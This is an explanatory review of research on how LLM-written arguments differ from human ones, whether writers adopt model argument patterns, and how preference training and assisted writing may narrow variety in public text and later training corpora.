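# AI-Written Argument and Its Effects on Human Reasoning and Later Training Data

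## The question and the evidence it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to give responses people prefer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used LLMs to plan, draft and edit all kinds of writing, including arguments in school essays, opinion columns and policy memos. Researchers in computer science, psychology and education are studying whether this changes which arguments people make and how they reason. They are also studying whether the resulting writing, once online, shapes the models that companies train next.

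On 9 August 2026 *The Washington Post* ran a guest column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, on universities and AI cheating. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* that Pangram, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, rated the column 100% AI-written. Schnell said that he wrote the essay from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT "to refine a few arguments" and check the grammar, and that the *Post* then put it through several rounds of editing. He also said there is evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

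"Refine a few arguments" could mean anything from tightening some sentences to supplying a reason that Schnell had not thought of. Neither the printed column nor the Pangram score is enough to determine which ChatGPT did.

A copy of the column could end up in a web crawl, an automated collection of public webpages. If a company then filtered the crawl and added it to a training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns, next year's model would become very slightly more likely to argue about cheating the way the column does. Nobody has shown that this happened to Schnell's page. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a large public web crawl, among the model's sources, but gives 6 August as the latest date of data collection, three days before the column ran. OpenAI's own crawler is also not designed to get past paywalls. Later models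 could still be trained on the column, through copies of the page if not the page itself.

### Five links

The story of the column contains five separate claims. Researchers can test each without waiting for the others.

| Link | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Models argue differently from people. | Given the same questions and the same length, models and people produce the same range of arguments, in the same proportions. |
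| Uptake | People who write with a model take over its argument patterns. | Writers whom researchers randomly assign a model come no closer to its patterns than writers working alone. |
| Carry-over | People keep the habits when they write unaided. | Those same writers, later working without the model, argue no differently from people who never had it. |
| Spread | Student and public writing has changed. | On comparable questions, essays and columns since 2022 simply continue the earlier trend. |
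| Feedback | Later models learn from the changed text. | Two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the changed text argue alike. |

An experiment with thirty writers can easily miss a real effect, so failing to find one does not by itself refute a link. An estimate near zero counts against a link only if it is precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

The claim that LLMs change how people reason depends on carry-over, but the claim about training data does not. Even if everyone argued exactly as before once they stopped using an LLM, public writing would still change for as long as people published assisted text, and later models would train on that text regardless of whose habits it reflected.

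Evidence for the first link is already strong. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Argument Collapse* that 65.3% of human writers' main arguments in *New York Times* debates were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Most of the arguments the models kept repeating also appeared in at least one human essay, so a reader would notice the difference only by comparing many essays.

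### How a model comes to favour some arguments

Language models first learn to predict text. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by minimizing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text.

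OpenAI puts the training text for GPT-6 Astra at more than ten trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same range for Claude Opus 5, whose sources include Common Crawl, licensed datasets and chats from users who allow it. Both companies also train on synthetic data, which is text they generate with models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to make some of the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Model output therefore reaches later models deliberately as well as through the web, and anyone testing the feedback link has to separate the two routes.

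Predicting text reproduces the imbalance of a corpus without adding to it. Imagine a corpus of 100 letters defending a public library, of which 70 appeal to children's reading, 25 to people looking for work and 5 to the need for somewhere warm in winter. The model that minimizes the sum above gives those reasons probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, so if we draw answers from it at random, the winter reason appears one time in twenty on average. Any further narrowing must have another cause, such as a model that learned the rare patterns poorly or a setting that makes the software choose likelier words.

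Another candidate is preference training, which rewards a model for responses that people, or models of people's judgments, rate highly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company engages crowd workers through outside platforms for work that includes "preference selection". If raters like the appeal to children's reading a little better, and training triples its weight while leaving the weights of the other two reasons unchanged, the shares become 87.5, 10.4 and 2.1 percent. The winter reason then loses more than half its share, although no rater objected to it. Real raters may well lean this way, since Kim and colleagues found that human-preference evaluators favoured both common arguments and LLM-written essays.

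### Four levels of an argument

Suppose the full text of a letter to a town council is: "Keep the library open on Sundays. Last winter all its computers were busy by noon, mostly with people applying for jobs." In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of such an argument. The first sentence is the claim and the second is the evidence. The step between them rests on a warrant, a general principle that writers often leave unsaid. One writer might believe that a town owes people without a computer at home some way to look for work. Another might send the same letter because they believe that a service people use to capacity is money well spent. If the computers went unused next winter, the second writer would have to drop the argument, but the first might not. Comparing texts can miss this difference in reasoning entirely.

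An LLM asked to improve the letter can change it at four levels, from shallowest to deepest. It can change the wording, as in "It is vital that the library remain accessible on Sundays", which makes the same case more stiffly. It can change the structure, so that the letter might open with the busy computers and leave the request until the end. It can change the support, for example by replacing the job-seekers with a sentence about libraries as hubs of lifelong learning. Finally, it can change the main argument to a request that the council consider a balanced schedule that reflects community needs and budget constraints, though the result still reads as a letter in favour of libraries.

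Kim and colleagues use nearly the same division. They call an essay's overall claim its main argument and group reasons, evidence, warrants and qualifications as sub-arguments. They treat paragraph-level structure separately. Their sub-argument measure can therefore detect a change in support but can't distinguish new evidence from a new warrant.

Newspapers apply their limits on AI to different levels of a piece, from its main argument to its wording, mostly without saying which. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller said he had of course used AI to help draft a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed attacking the Treasury secretary. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) reported that the paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him, saying the question was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument". Gigot's standard applies to the main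 argument. Earlier that month the *Financial Times*, which bans AI from the writing process, had put a note on a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann because AI had condensed his longer draft. Condensing affects more than wording, because whoever shortens a draft decides which reasons to keep.

### Persuasion, adoption and composition

An argument written by a model can change a reader's opinion or the way the reader argues. One reader may be persuaded by a model's case for Sunday opening but defend it in her own manner, with a story about her grandmother. Another may still oppose Sunday opening but start to write as the model does, conceding the other side's point first and closing with a measured proposal. An opinion survey would detect only the first reader's change.

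Adoption also differs from using AI-written text in a single essay. A writer can accept a paragraph from ChatGPT, as a senator accepts one from a speechwriter, without reasoning any differently afterward.

A composition effect is a change in a body of text that occurs because more of it is machine-written, even if people write as they did before. Suppose 20% of human-written columns and 80% of machine-written ones open with a direct claim. If the machine-written share of an opinion page rises from zero to 10%, the overall rate rises from 20% to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. If the overall rate rose to 30% instead, the rate among human-written columns must also have risen, to about 24%. This calculation depends on an estimate of the machine-written share, which can be wrong because detectors make errors.

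Following the same writers over time does not remove the problem. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tracked ten veteran reporters, chosen because a detector had flagged at least three recent articles by each. The flagged share of their work rose from about zero before 2023 to over 40% in 2025. A comparison of their old and new articles might show new ways of building a story, but the whole change could come from paragraphs the reporters did not write. Researchers would need text the reporters wrote without AI to tell whether the reporters themselves had changed.

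### The case that shared models standardize thought

The broadest version of the worry is in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. It argues that groups whose members approach a problem differently can outperform groups of the most able individuals, so a society can lose something when people converge, even if each of them does better work. LLMs learn from text that overrepresents English-speaking, well-off populations, and preference training narrows their range further. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models, and what they write with them enters public discourse and the next training corpus.

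Sourati and colleagues trace this through language, perspective and reasoning, and the evidence weakens in that order. The evidence on language is direct. When LLMs polished Reddit posts, news articles, scientific abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and it became harder to predict the author's politics, personality, gender or age from them. On perspective, they cite researchers who asked GPT-3.5 survey questions about values and morals a thousand times, at a setting meant to maximize variation. The answers still varied much less than people's, and were closest to those of people in Western, educated, rich societies. They also cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a model designed to favor or oppose it. Their writing reflected the model's slant, and their opinions shifted the same way in a later survey. This is good evidence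 that the model persuaded people, but it doesn't show whether they argued differently afterward.

For reasoning, the main worry is about chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The method works so well that developers and users have adopted it widely, and Sourati and colleagues fear that explicit, linear reasoning will displace intuitive and abstract styles that are harder to model. In one task, GPT-4o had to learn labels for vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule while a few broke it. With chain-of-thought prompting it took four times as long, because the steps overgeneralized from the regular cases. But this experiment tested a model, and by now an old one, so it doesn't show whether people who constantly read step-by-step reasoning become less able to reason in other ways. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term cognitive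 effects as an open question and note the lack of longitudinal studies, which would follow the same people over time.

The paper's account of the mechanism is also less secure than its broad claims suggest. A 2025 preprint under the same title claimed that next-token prediction inherently smooths over outliers, which the library arithmetic contradicts. The published version attributes the effect to the training process more generally, which is easier to defend.

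Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that people who never use an LLM may still feel pressure to write like those around them who do. If he is right, studies that use non-users as a control group will underestimate the effect of LLMs.

### What else could happen

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts or ideas across a group of writers, whether or not their quality changes. Variety can fall because bad arguments are disappearing. If twenty students each replace a muddled reason with the same sound one, their essays become both more alike and better. Sourati and colleagues review experiments in which help from ChatGPT made ideas more detailed but also more alike, with the largest gains for less experienced and less creative writers. They also accept that a standard language can protect speakers of nonstandard dialects from prejudice. Studies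 of variety therefore need to rate quality too, and to record which arguments disappeared.

People may also push back. DW reported that the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* stopped running columns by its former editor-in-chief, Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, after it emerged that he had used AI to compose opinion pieces. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) reports that LinkedIn users have clicked a new button labelled "Seems like AI slop" more than a million times. If a writer now cuts every sentence like "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice", from Druckenmiller's op-ed, LLMs have had a lasting effect on that writer, but the opposite of the one Sourati and colleagues fear. Resistance of this sort probably works best on wording, because readers notice wording more easily than a borrowed warrant, the assumption that connects evidence to a claim.

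Or the effects may be limited to wording. Druckenmiller likened AI to a calculator, and his readers in finance paid more attention to what he said about the bond market than to how he said it. If he is typical, measures of style will change, but main arguments and the support for them will not. His word and his editor's are weak evidence that only the wording changed, though, because people who write with a model often accept a continuation that seems good enough and may not remember afterwards which reasons were theirs. Drafts would be better evidence. In Schnell's case, that would mean comparing the text he gave ChatGPT with the text he got back, and checking the wording, main arguments and support separately.

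## Comparing the arguments models write with those people write

To test whether models argue differently from people, researchers put the same question to both, identify the arguments in each answer, and count how often two answers contain the same argument. The results depend on what the researchers count as the same argument and which people they choose for the comparison.

### How to count shared arguments

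For *Argument Collapse*, Kim and colleagues took 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature in which invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. They added 448 replies of about 1,150 words from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review* to see whether the results held for longer pieces. They left out questions whose answers would change within a year, because a recent model's training data may include information that writers at the time could not have had.

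They then collected 23,381 essays from five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) under three conditions. In the default condition, a model received only the question and brief instructions on length and evidence. In the diversity condition, it had to write a set of essays in one response and vary their positions, reasons and structure as much as possible. In the guided condition, it received one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote as that person.

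Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then reduced each essay to a one-sentence main argument and a list of sub-arguments. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 of the human essays and found that all the main arguments were faithful and no important supporting reason was missing.

The same model then compared the arguments within each debate, two at a time, and gave each pair one of four labels. Suppose a resident writes that the town library should open on Sundays so that people without a computer can apply for jobs. Another letter making the same point in different words is equivalent. One that makes the point and adds that the town should hire a weekend assistant has strong overlap. A call for Sunday opening because families are free that day has weak overlap, and an argument against Sunday opening is different. Kim and colleagues count equivalent and strong overlap as a match.

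An argument is unique if it matches no other argument from the same group in the same debate. Large groups give every argument more chances of a match, so a fair comparison needs equal sample sizes. For a group of n arguments, where argument i has dᵢ matches, the expected share of unique arguments in a random sample of m is

Uₘ = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each fraction is the probability that, if argument i is in the sample, none of its matches is.

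In a hypothetical example, nine residents and five models write about Sunday opening, and m is 5. Two residents make the same argument about job-seekers, and the other seven each argue something different. For those seven, d = 0 and the fraction is 1. For the two who agree, d = 1 and the fraction is C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 1/2, because half of the samples of five that contain one of them also contain the other. The human rate is (7 × 1 + 2 × 1/2)/9 = 8/9, or 89%. Without the adjustment it would be 7/9, or 78%, and the residents would look less varied merely because more of them wrote. If all five models propose a trial period, each has four matches, so every fraction is 0 and the model rate is 0.

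As a last step, two of the researchers checked the judge, Gemini, by labelling 100 pairs of main arguments themselves. They agreed with each other 90% of the time on whether a pair matched, and Gemini agreed with each of them 93% of the time. Gemini agreed with them on the exact label only 69% and 63% of the time, so its judgments of whether a pair matched are much more reliable than its finer grades.

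Random errors at this rate would make the gap between people and models look smaller than it is. Suppose five essays make five different arguments, and the judge wrongly matches 5% of pairs. Each essay has four chances of a false match, so the measured unique rate falls from 100% to 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Errors would have much less effect on five essays that all make the same argument, because one of them would look unique only if the judge missed all four of its matches. It would be a bigger problem if Gemini matched two abstract claims more readily than two concrete ones, because it would then exaggerate how similar the essays are in whichever group writes more abstractly. Researchers could test for this by checking the judge on human pairs and model pairs separately.

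### Main arguments

In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

The 3.4% covers only the most typical essay from each model. Kim and colleagues chose it from several of the model's default essays, then compared the five chosen essays with each other. The figure therefore shows that models from five companies have nearly the same most typical argument, but it doesn't measure how often each model makes a different one. If five models each made the common argument in 60% of their essays and a one-off argument in the other 40%, their typical essays would all make the same argument, for a unique rate of 0. But if we drew one essay at random from each model, about 42% of the arguments would be unique on average.

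The models' main arguments do look alike. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Others wrote that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five main arguments began with "While" and weighed better government services against a threat to democratic accountability.

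On questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of default model essays. The evidence for this gap is weaker because only one researcher checked the model's labels, on 20 essays, and agreed with 70% of them.

Some of these debates may have been in the models' training data, so Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six newest *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. In those forums, 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of model arguments were unique. This check is useful but small. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training cutoff, but only one clearly appeared after GPT's and one after Claude's, and the makers of the other two models don't disclose their cutoffs. Memorization also seems unlikely to explain the gap, since a model that had memorized a debate would have more of the human arguments to draw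 on.

### Reasons and structure

People who defend the same position often do so for different reasons. To compare only the reasons, Kim and colleagues looked for debates in which at least three people and all five models' typical essays defended the same main argument. Only 16 of the 195 debates qualified. The table gives the share of unique sub-arguments in these debates, first with the usual definition of a match and then with a stricter one that counts only equivalent pairs.

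| Essays compared | Unique sub-arguments, usual definition | Unique sub-arguments, strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Five models, default | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Five models, asked for variety | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| One model, guided by different writers | 18.4% | 72.7% |
| Five models, guided by the same writer | 6.8% | 56.4% |

Whether most of the models' reasons count as shared or unique depends on how we define "shared". The gap between people and default models is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers because it is about the same under either definition, at 32 and 34 percentage points.

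The guided condition is closest to how many people use a model, which is to bring an opinion and ask for help defending it. Guidance helped less than one might expect. When the same model wrote for several people, 18.4% of its reasons were unique, less than half the human rate. Guidance also did not bring the models' reasons closer to those people had given, since the overlap with human sub-arguments was 42.9% with guidance and 43.8% without.

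To see how the reasons differed in kind, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini two sets of sub-arguments at a time without labelling the human set. The human sub-arguments tended to name a particular case, cause or remedy, while the models' were more general and hedged. In a debate on cybersecurity, one person wrote that companies could prevent many breaches with complex passwords and frequent software patches. MiniMax wrote that security failures create externalities that extend far beyond the company responsible. Both claims may be true, but a critic can check the first against a list of breaches and would struggle to find evidence against the second.

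General reasons can also support more conclusions. In 26 debates, Kim and colleagues paired essays that took opposite sides. Human pairs shared 6.5% of their sub-arguments and model pairs shared 12.7%, even though the model essays came from the diversity condition. One model essay supported allowing doping in sport because drug tests favour wealthy athletes who can afford to evade them. Another supported keeping the ban because legal doping would favour wealthy nations with better drugs.

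Models also organize their essays differently from people. Gemini labelled each paragraph by its function, such as stating the thesis, supporting it, answering an objection or making a proposal. In the *Times* essays, models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people. They followed it with further support 36.0% of the time, compared with 50.5% for people. If the library letter were an essay, a model would be more likely than a person to go straight from the busy computers to what the council should do, without first saying more about who was using them.

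In *Boston Review*, too, models turned quickly to proposals more often than people did (17.7% versus 7.2%). But the full sequence of thesis, support and proposal, which models overused in the short essays, was rare there for both groups, so models may overuse it only in short pieces. All these percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled the roles of 83 paragraphs, their labels matched exactly on only 54%, and Gemini matched the labels they finally agreed on for 51%.

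### Which people to compare with

Room for Debate was meant to present disagreements, so its editors probably invited writers who would disagree. Nine writers chosen that way will produce more unique arguments than nine people chosen at random, so 65.3% is likely too high for the general public. Comparing reasons within one main argument reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an editor who invites both an economist and a nurse will get different reasons even when the two agree.

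Studies also find that AI writing is less varied than writing by people whom no editor selected. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) measured variety with semantic embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with similar texts close together. Essays that participants wrote without AI had a dispersion, or spread in meaning, of 0.179. Essays written entirely by AI had a dispersion of 0.065, which is 63.6% lower.

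A larger comparison uses public comments on proposed US federal regulations. Anyone can submit a comment, and the agency has to answer the significant points raised. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked five models for feedback on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared it with 43,371 distinct claims from real commenters. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a human one. Most of the rest were new points about topics that commenters had discussed.

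People and models also made different kinds of argument. Appeals to values made up 26.6% of human claims and 4.5% of GPT-5-mini's, while appeals to experience made up 5.8% and 0.8%, respectively. Procedural arguments made up 15.7% of human claims and 60.3% of the model's. Human commenters focused on a few provisions that mattered to them and ignored more than half of each proposal, while the models commented on nearly everything.

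GPT-5-mini also opposed proposals far less often than people did (5.1% of claims compared with 30.4%) and asked for changes far more often (85.9% compared with 43.8%). This looks like the hedging in the *Times* debates, but the task may have encouraged it, because the benchmark question is how a proposed rule should change, while members of the public can write in just to oppose it.

The DOCKET baseline also leaves out much of the repetition in human argument. Advocacy groups often supply a text for thousands of supporters to send, and Spangher and colleagues merged these near-identical comments before extracting claims. A 2017 proceeding on internet rules drew 25 million comments, many of them from such campaigns. Whether people's arguments are more varied than models' therefore depends partly on whether a form letter is counted once or every time it is sent. Counting it once is right for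 finding out which arguments people can come up with, but not for describing what an official actually receives.

*emb-diversity* (2026) seems to contradict the other results. It compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same topics. The two sets were almost equally varied when measured by semantic embeddings, with an average distance between essays of 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. The human essays were clearly more varied only in style. The embedding distances are probably so close because the average includes pairs of essays on different topics, which will be far apart whoever wrote them. If 800 essays are spread evenly over 20 topics, about 95% of all pairs are of this kind, so similarity within a topic hardly affects the average.

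When the comparison is within a topic, models' writing is again more similar in meaning than people's. According to *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), six models' feedback on student essays was 27% to 50% more similar, as measured by embeddings, than human feedback on the same topic. The range rose to between 48% and 59% after the researchers masked superficial variation, so part of the models' apparent variety was only in the surface of the text.

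### Less varied but possibly better

None of this shows that human arguments are better. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) examines quality as well as style, using r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and ask others to change it. For 13,498 posts on social and political questions, it compares the most and least upvoted direct replies with replies from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. All the human replies predate the common use of LLMs.

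The comparison covered 301 linguistic features, such as the variety of the vocabulary, and 27 features of argument quality, such as whether a claim comes with a justification. The gap for each feature is the average distance the human scores would have to move to match the distribution of the model scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' arguments were closer to textbook standards of good argument, scoring higher on impact (a gap of 0.31), constructive engagement with the other person's points (0.28), rhetorical effectiveness (0.24), explicit respect (0.23) and cogency (0.18). People referred more to others in the discussion (0.35), expressed more negative emotion (0.18) and more often asked for a justification (0.13).

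The scores come from software trained on earlier collections of rated arguments, and one of the paper's examples is a reason to treat them with caution. In response to a post about automation making people unnecessary, a person wrote that Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week, that people now work longer than ever, and that there is no reason to expect this to change soon. GPT-3.5 replied that automation could create jobs in industries we can't yet imagine, like the social media managers of today. The human reply scored 0.23 for impact and the model's scored 0.99. Many readers would probably rate the two closer together, and some would rate the human reply higher.

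The vocabulary result should also be read with caution. People used more distinct words relative to the length of their replies, but this ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. The human reply about Keynes was the shorter of the two.

Dönmez and colleagues also found convergence between models. When two models answered the same post, their quality scores had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.25 between a model and the most upvoted human reply, perhaps partly because the models stayed closer than people did to the style and quality of the original post. These three models are now very old, and each answered only one version of the prompt. But results from GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries suggest that the convergence persisted as models improved.

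### Asking for variety

Models can write varied arguments when asked for them. In the diversity condition, the share of unique main arguments within one model's set of essays was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini, compared with 62% for people, measured the same way. Most users never see this variety because they ask for one essay.

A varied set of model arguments can still miss arguments that people make. A typical model's set covered 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments people made in a debate. All five models together covered 73.9%. They covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. They tended to miss specific examples and narrow proposals. In a debate on overcrowded national parks, none of the models suggested one writer's proposal to raise entrance fees and spend the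 money on overdue maintenance.

A model that covers half of the human main arguments may do at least as well as people would. If 62% of those arguments match no other writer's in the same debate, the other writers together cover only 38%, less than the model covers with a set of the same size. But editors who avoid duplicates lower that 38%. A second panel, invited independently, might cover more, and without one we can't say whether half is low.

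Between 40% and 52% of the models' main arguments in the diversity condition matched no argument by a human writer. Kim and colleagues treat this as a sign that the added variety lies largely outside human debate, but a human writer's argument is even more likely to match none made by the other human writers.

More worryingly, different models can also come up with the same new arguments. In the Silicon Valley debate, all five models argued that the movement of technology workers into government was a necessary corrective for public services. In a debate on veganism, all five argued that it can't be good for everyone until plant-based food is affordable and accessible. None of the human writers in either debate made these arguments. If thousands of people separately ask models for an unusual angle, many may get the same one.

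Asking a model to write as different kinds of people has similar limits. When Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5 write as seven kinds of commenter, including a labor union and a law firm, the share of human claims it covered rose from 37.8% to 60.4%, mostly because it wrote several times as many claims. The share of its own claims that matched a human one rose only from 18.1% to 20.3%.

### Preference training and other causes

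The previous section described how preference training could turn a slight preference for common arguments into a strong tendency to make them. Kim and colleagues tested for such a preference using six automatic evaluators. Three are reward models, which learn to score text as human raters would and which developers can use to steer training. All six favoured essays with a shared main argument over essays with a unique one in the 102 debates that contained both kinds. For human essays, they did so in 59% to 75% of debates, although the lowest figure was not statistically significant.

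Kim and colleagues used six evaluators to compare 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model made the same main argument. Both general-purpose reward models rated the model's essay higher in every debate. Three other evaluators did so in 89% to 96% of debates, and a reward model for creative writing did so in about half.

Developers who train models with evaluators like these will push the models toward common arguments. But an argument may be common because it is good, in which case the evaluators are right to prefer it. For human essays, the evaluator that scored argument quality also preferred shared arguments in 62% of debates. Researchers have to hold quality constant to show a bias toward familiar arguments.

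Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training favours familiar text because the people who rate responses do. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar, and Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in the ratings developers use for preference training. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the result, raters favour responses to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct responses. Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

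The library example in the previous section raised the weight of one argument and kept the weights of the other two the same. A bias toward probable answers instead cuts the rarest arguments' shares by the largest proportion. In a simple model of this bias, training raises the probability of each answer to a power greater than 1 and then rescales the results to total 100%. If the power is 2, the library shares of 70%, 25% and 5% become 88.3%, 11.3% and 0.5%. The rarest reason, the need for somewhere warm in winter, goes from one answer in 20 to about one in 220.

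Preference training is only one cause, and in some models a minor one. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers first. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each training stage for Olmo 3, a family of small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed.

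One version, Think, learned to reason step by step from examples written by two other models. It lost 62% of its variety during this fine-tuning and only another 4% in preference training. Its losses were steeper on prompts about contested values, at 78%. A second version, Instruct, learned from a broader mix of examples and lost 38% in fine-tuning and then 23% in preference training. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for doing set tasks correctly, kept 93% of their variety.

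Some of the variety that models lose in training was not worth keeping, because untuned models often ramble or get things wrong, and training removes many of those answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, only 38% of the fall in variety remained on one set of programming tasks, while 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Arguments have no answer key, so nobody can measure in the same way how much of their lost variety came from removing bad ones.

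Karouzos and colleagues also found that the variety of words in the trained models' writing held steady or rose while the variety of meaning fell. A teacher or editor who compares the wording of two such essays could easily miss that they make the same argument.

### Restoring variety

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training. A user who wants a reason to open the library on Sundays asks for five, each with its probability, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. This can bring out more of what the model learned in its original training than asking for a single reason, which tends to produce the most typical answer.

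It is unclear how much the probabilities add. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with asking for many answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage on the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model scored 92.4% on the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list, which the diversity prompt in *Argument Collapse* also did.

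Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't fix the loss of variety by themselves. They found that a model's answers didn't become more varied when it answered without reasoning first. However, the diversity prompt shows that a well-chosen request can recover much of the variety in main arguments. It recovers less of the variety in reasons, and it helps only people who think to use it.

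Other methods change how the software picks answers or change the model itself. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) describes a sampling method that makes opinions less probable once the model has given them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each call up a different way of answering. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews proposals to train separate reward models for groups of raters who disagree, so that averaging doesn't erase a minority's preferences.

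*PRISM* (2026), which trains models to produce varied answers on demand, reports gains in mathematics and programming. In those fields, a program can often check whether an unusual answer is correct, so developers can reward variety without rewarding mistakes. For arguments, developers would have to rely on people or automatic evaluators to tell good unusual reasons from bad ones, and the automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested tend to favor common reasons.

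## Testing how a model changes an argument as it is written

Models may argue differently from people without changing the arguments of writers who use them, because a writer may accept only spelling corrections. Researchers have two main ways to find out how much of a model's argument ends up in the writer's. They can randomly assign some people to write with a model and others without one, then compare the essays. Or they can have a model edit texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, then compare the result with the original or with the author's own revision.

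A randomized experiment shows how people use a model, including whether they ignore it. But each person writes only one essay, so we never see what they would have written under the other condition. Having a model rewrite existing texts gives us both versions, but the original author can't reject the changes. If the model replaces the job-seekers in our library letter with a line about lifelong learning, the rewriting study counts that as a changed reason, although the real author might have changed it back.

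### One essay question, 100 writers

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses both designs. For the first, the researchers recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, or not at all.

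The researchers classed 28 of those 55 as light users, because these people reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and the chat logs were consistent with this. The other 27 were heavy users.

GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered the question with a yes, a no or neither. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative difference, so the shares could be 34% and 20%, or 68% and 40%. Heavy users also relied less on personal experience and more on statistics and expert opinion, and their essays contained about half as many pronouns. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

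The paper reproduces essays by two heavy users who had never met. Both essays cite a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, and both say that above an income of about $75,000 a year, more money adds little to life satisfaction. One says the same about emotional well-being. Both are wrong about life satisfaction. The study is titled *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*.

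### Heavy users chose to be heavy users

Random assignment makes the 55 people with access comparable to the 45 without. Abdulhai and colleagues explain on the project's website that they split the group with access by the participants' own choices, so random assignment does not make the 27 heavy users comparable to any other group.

People who rely heavily on a model can write neutral essays more often than average even if the model changes nobody's stance. Suppose that 100 people write about Sunday opening at the library, and half of them have firm views. With or without a model, 10% of the firm half and 50% of the undecided half write neutral essays, which makes 30% overall. Everyone is then offered a model, and 20% of the firm half and 80% of the undecided half let it do most of the writing. These heavy users are 10 people with firm views and 40 without, and 21 of the 50 write neutral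 essays. That is 42%, which is 40% higher than the overall rate.

Something like this may have happened in the experiment. One of the two heavy users asked the model for an opening paragraph arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness, so the request already took a balanced position. But this person had first asked the model for ideas, and one of the ideas it listed was very similar, so it is hard to tell even from the full chat log whether the position came from the user or the model. The other heavy user asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, then one that did justice to both.

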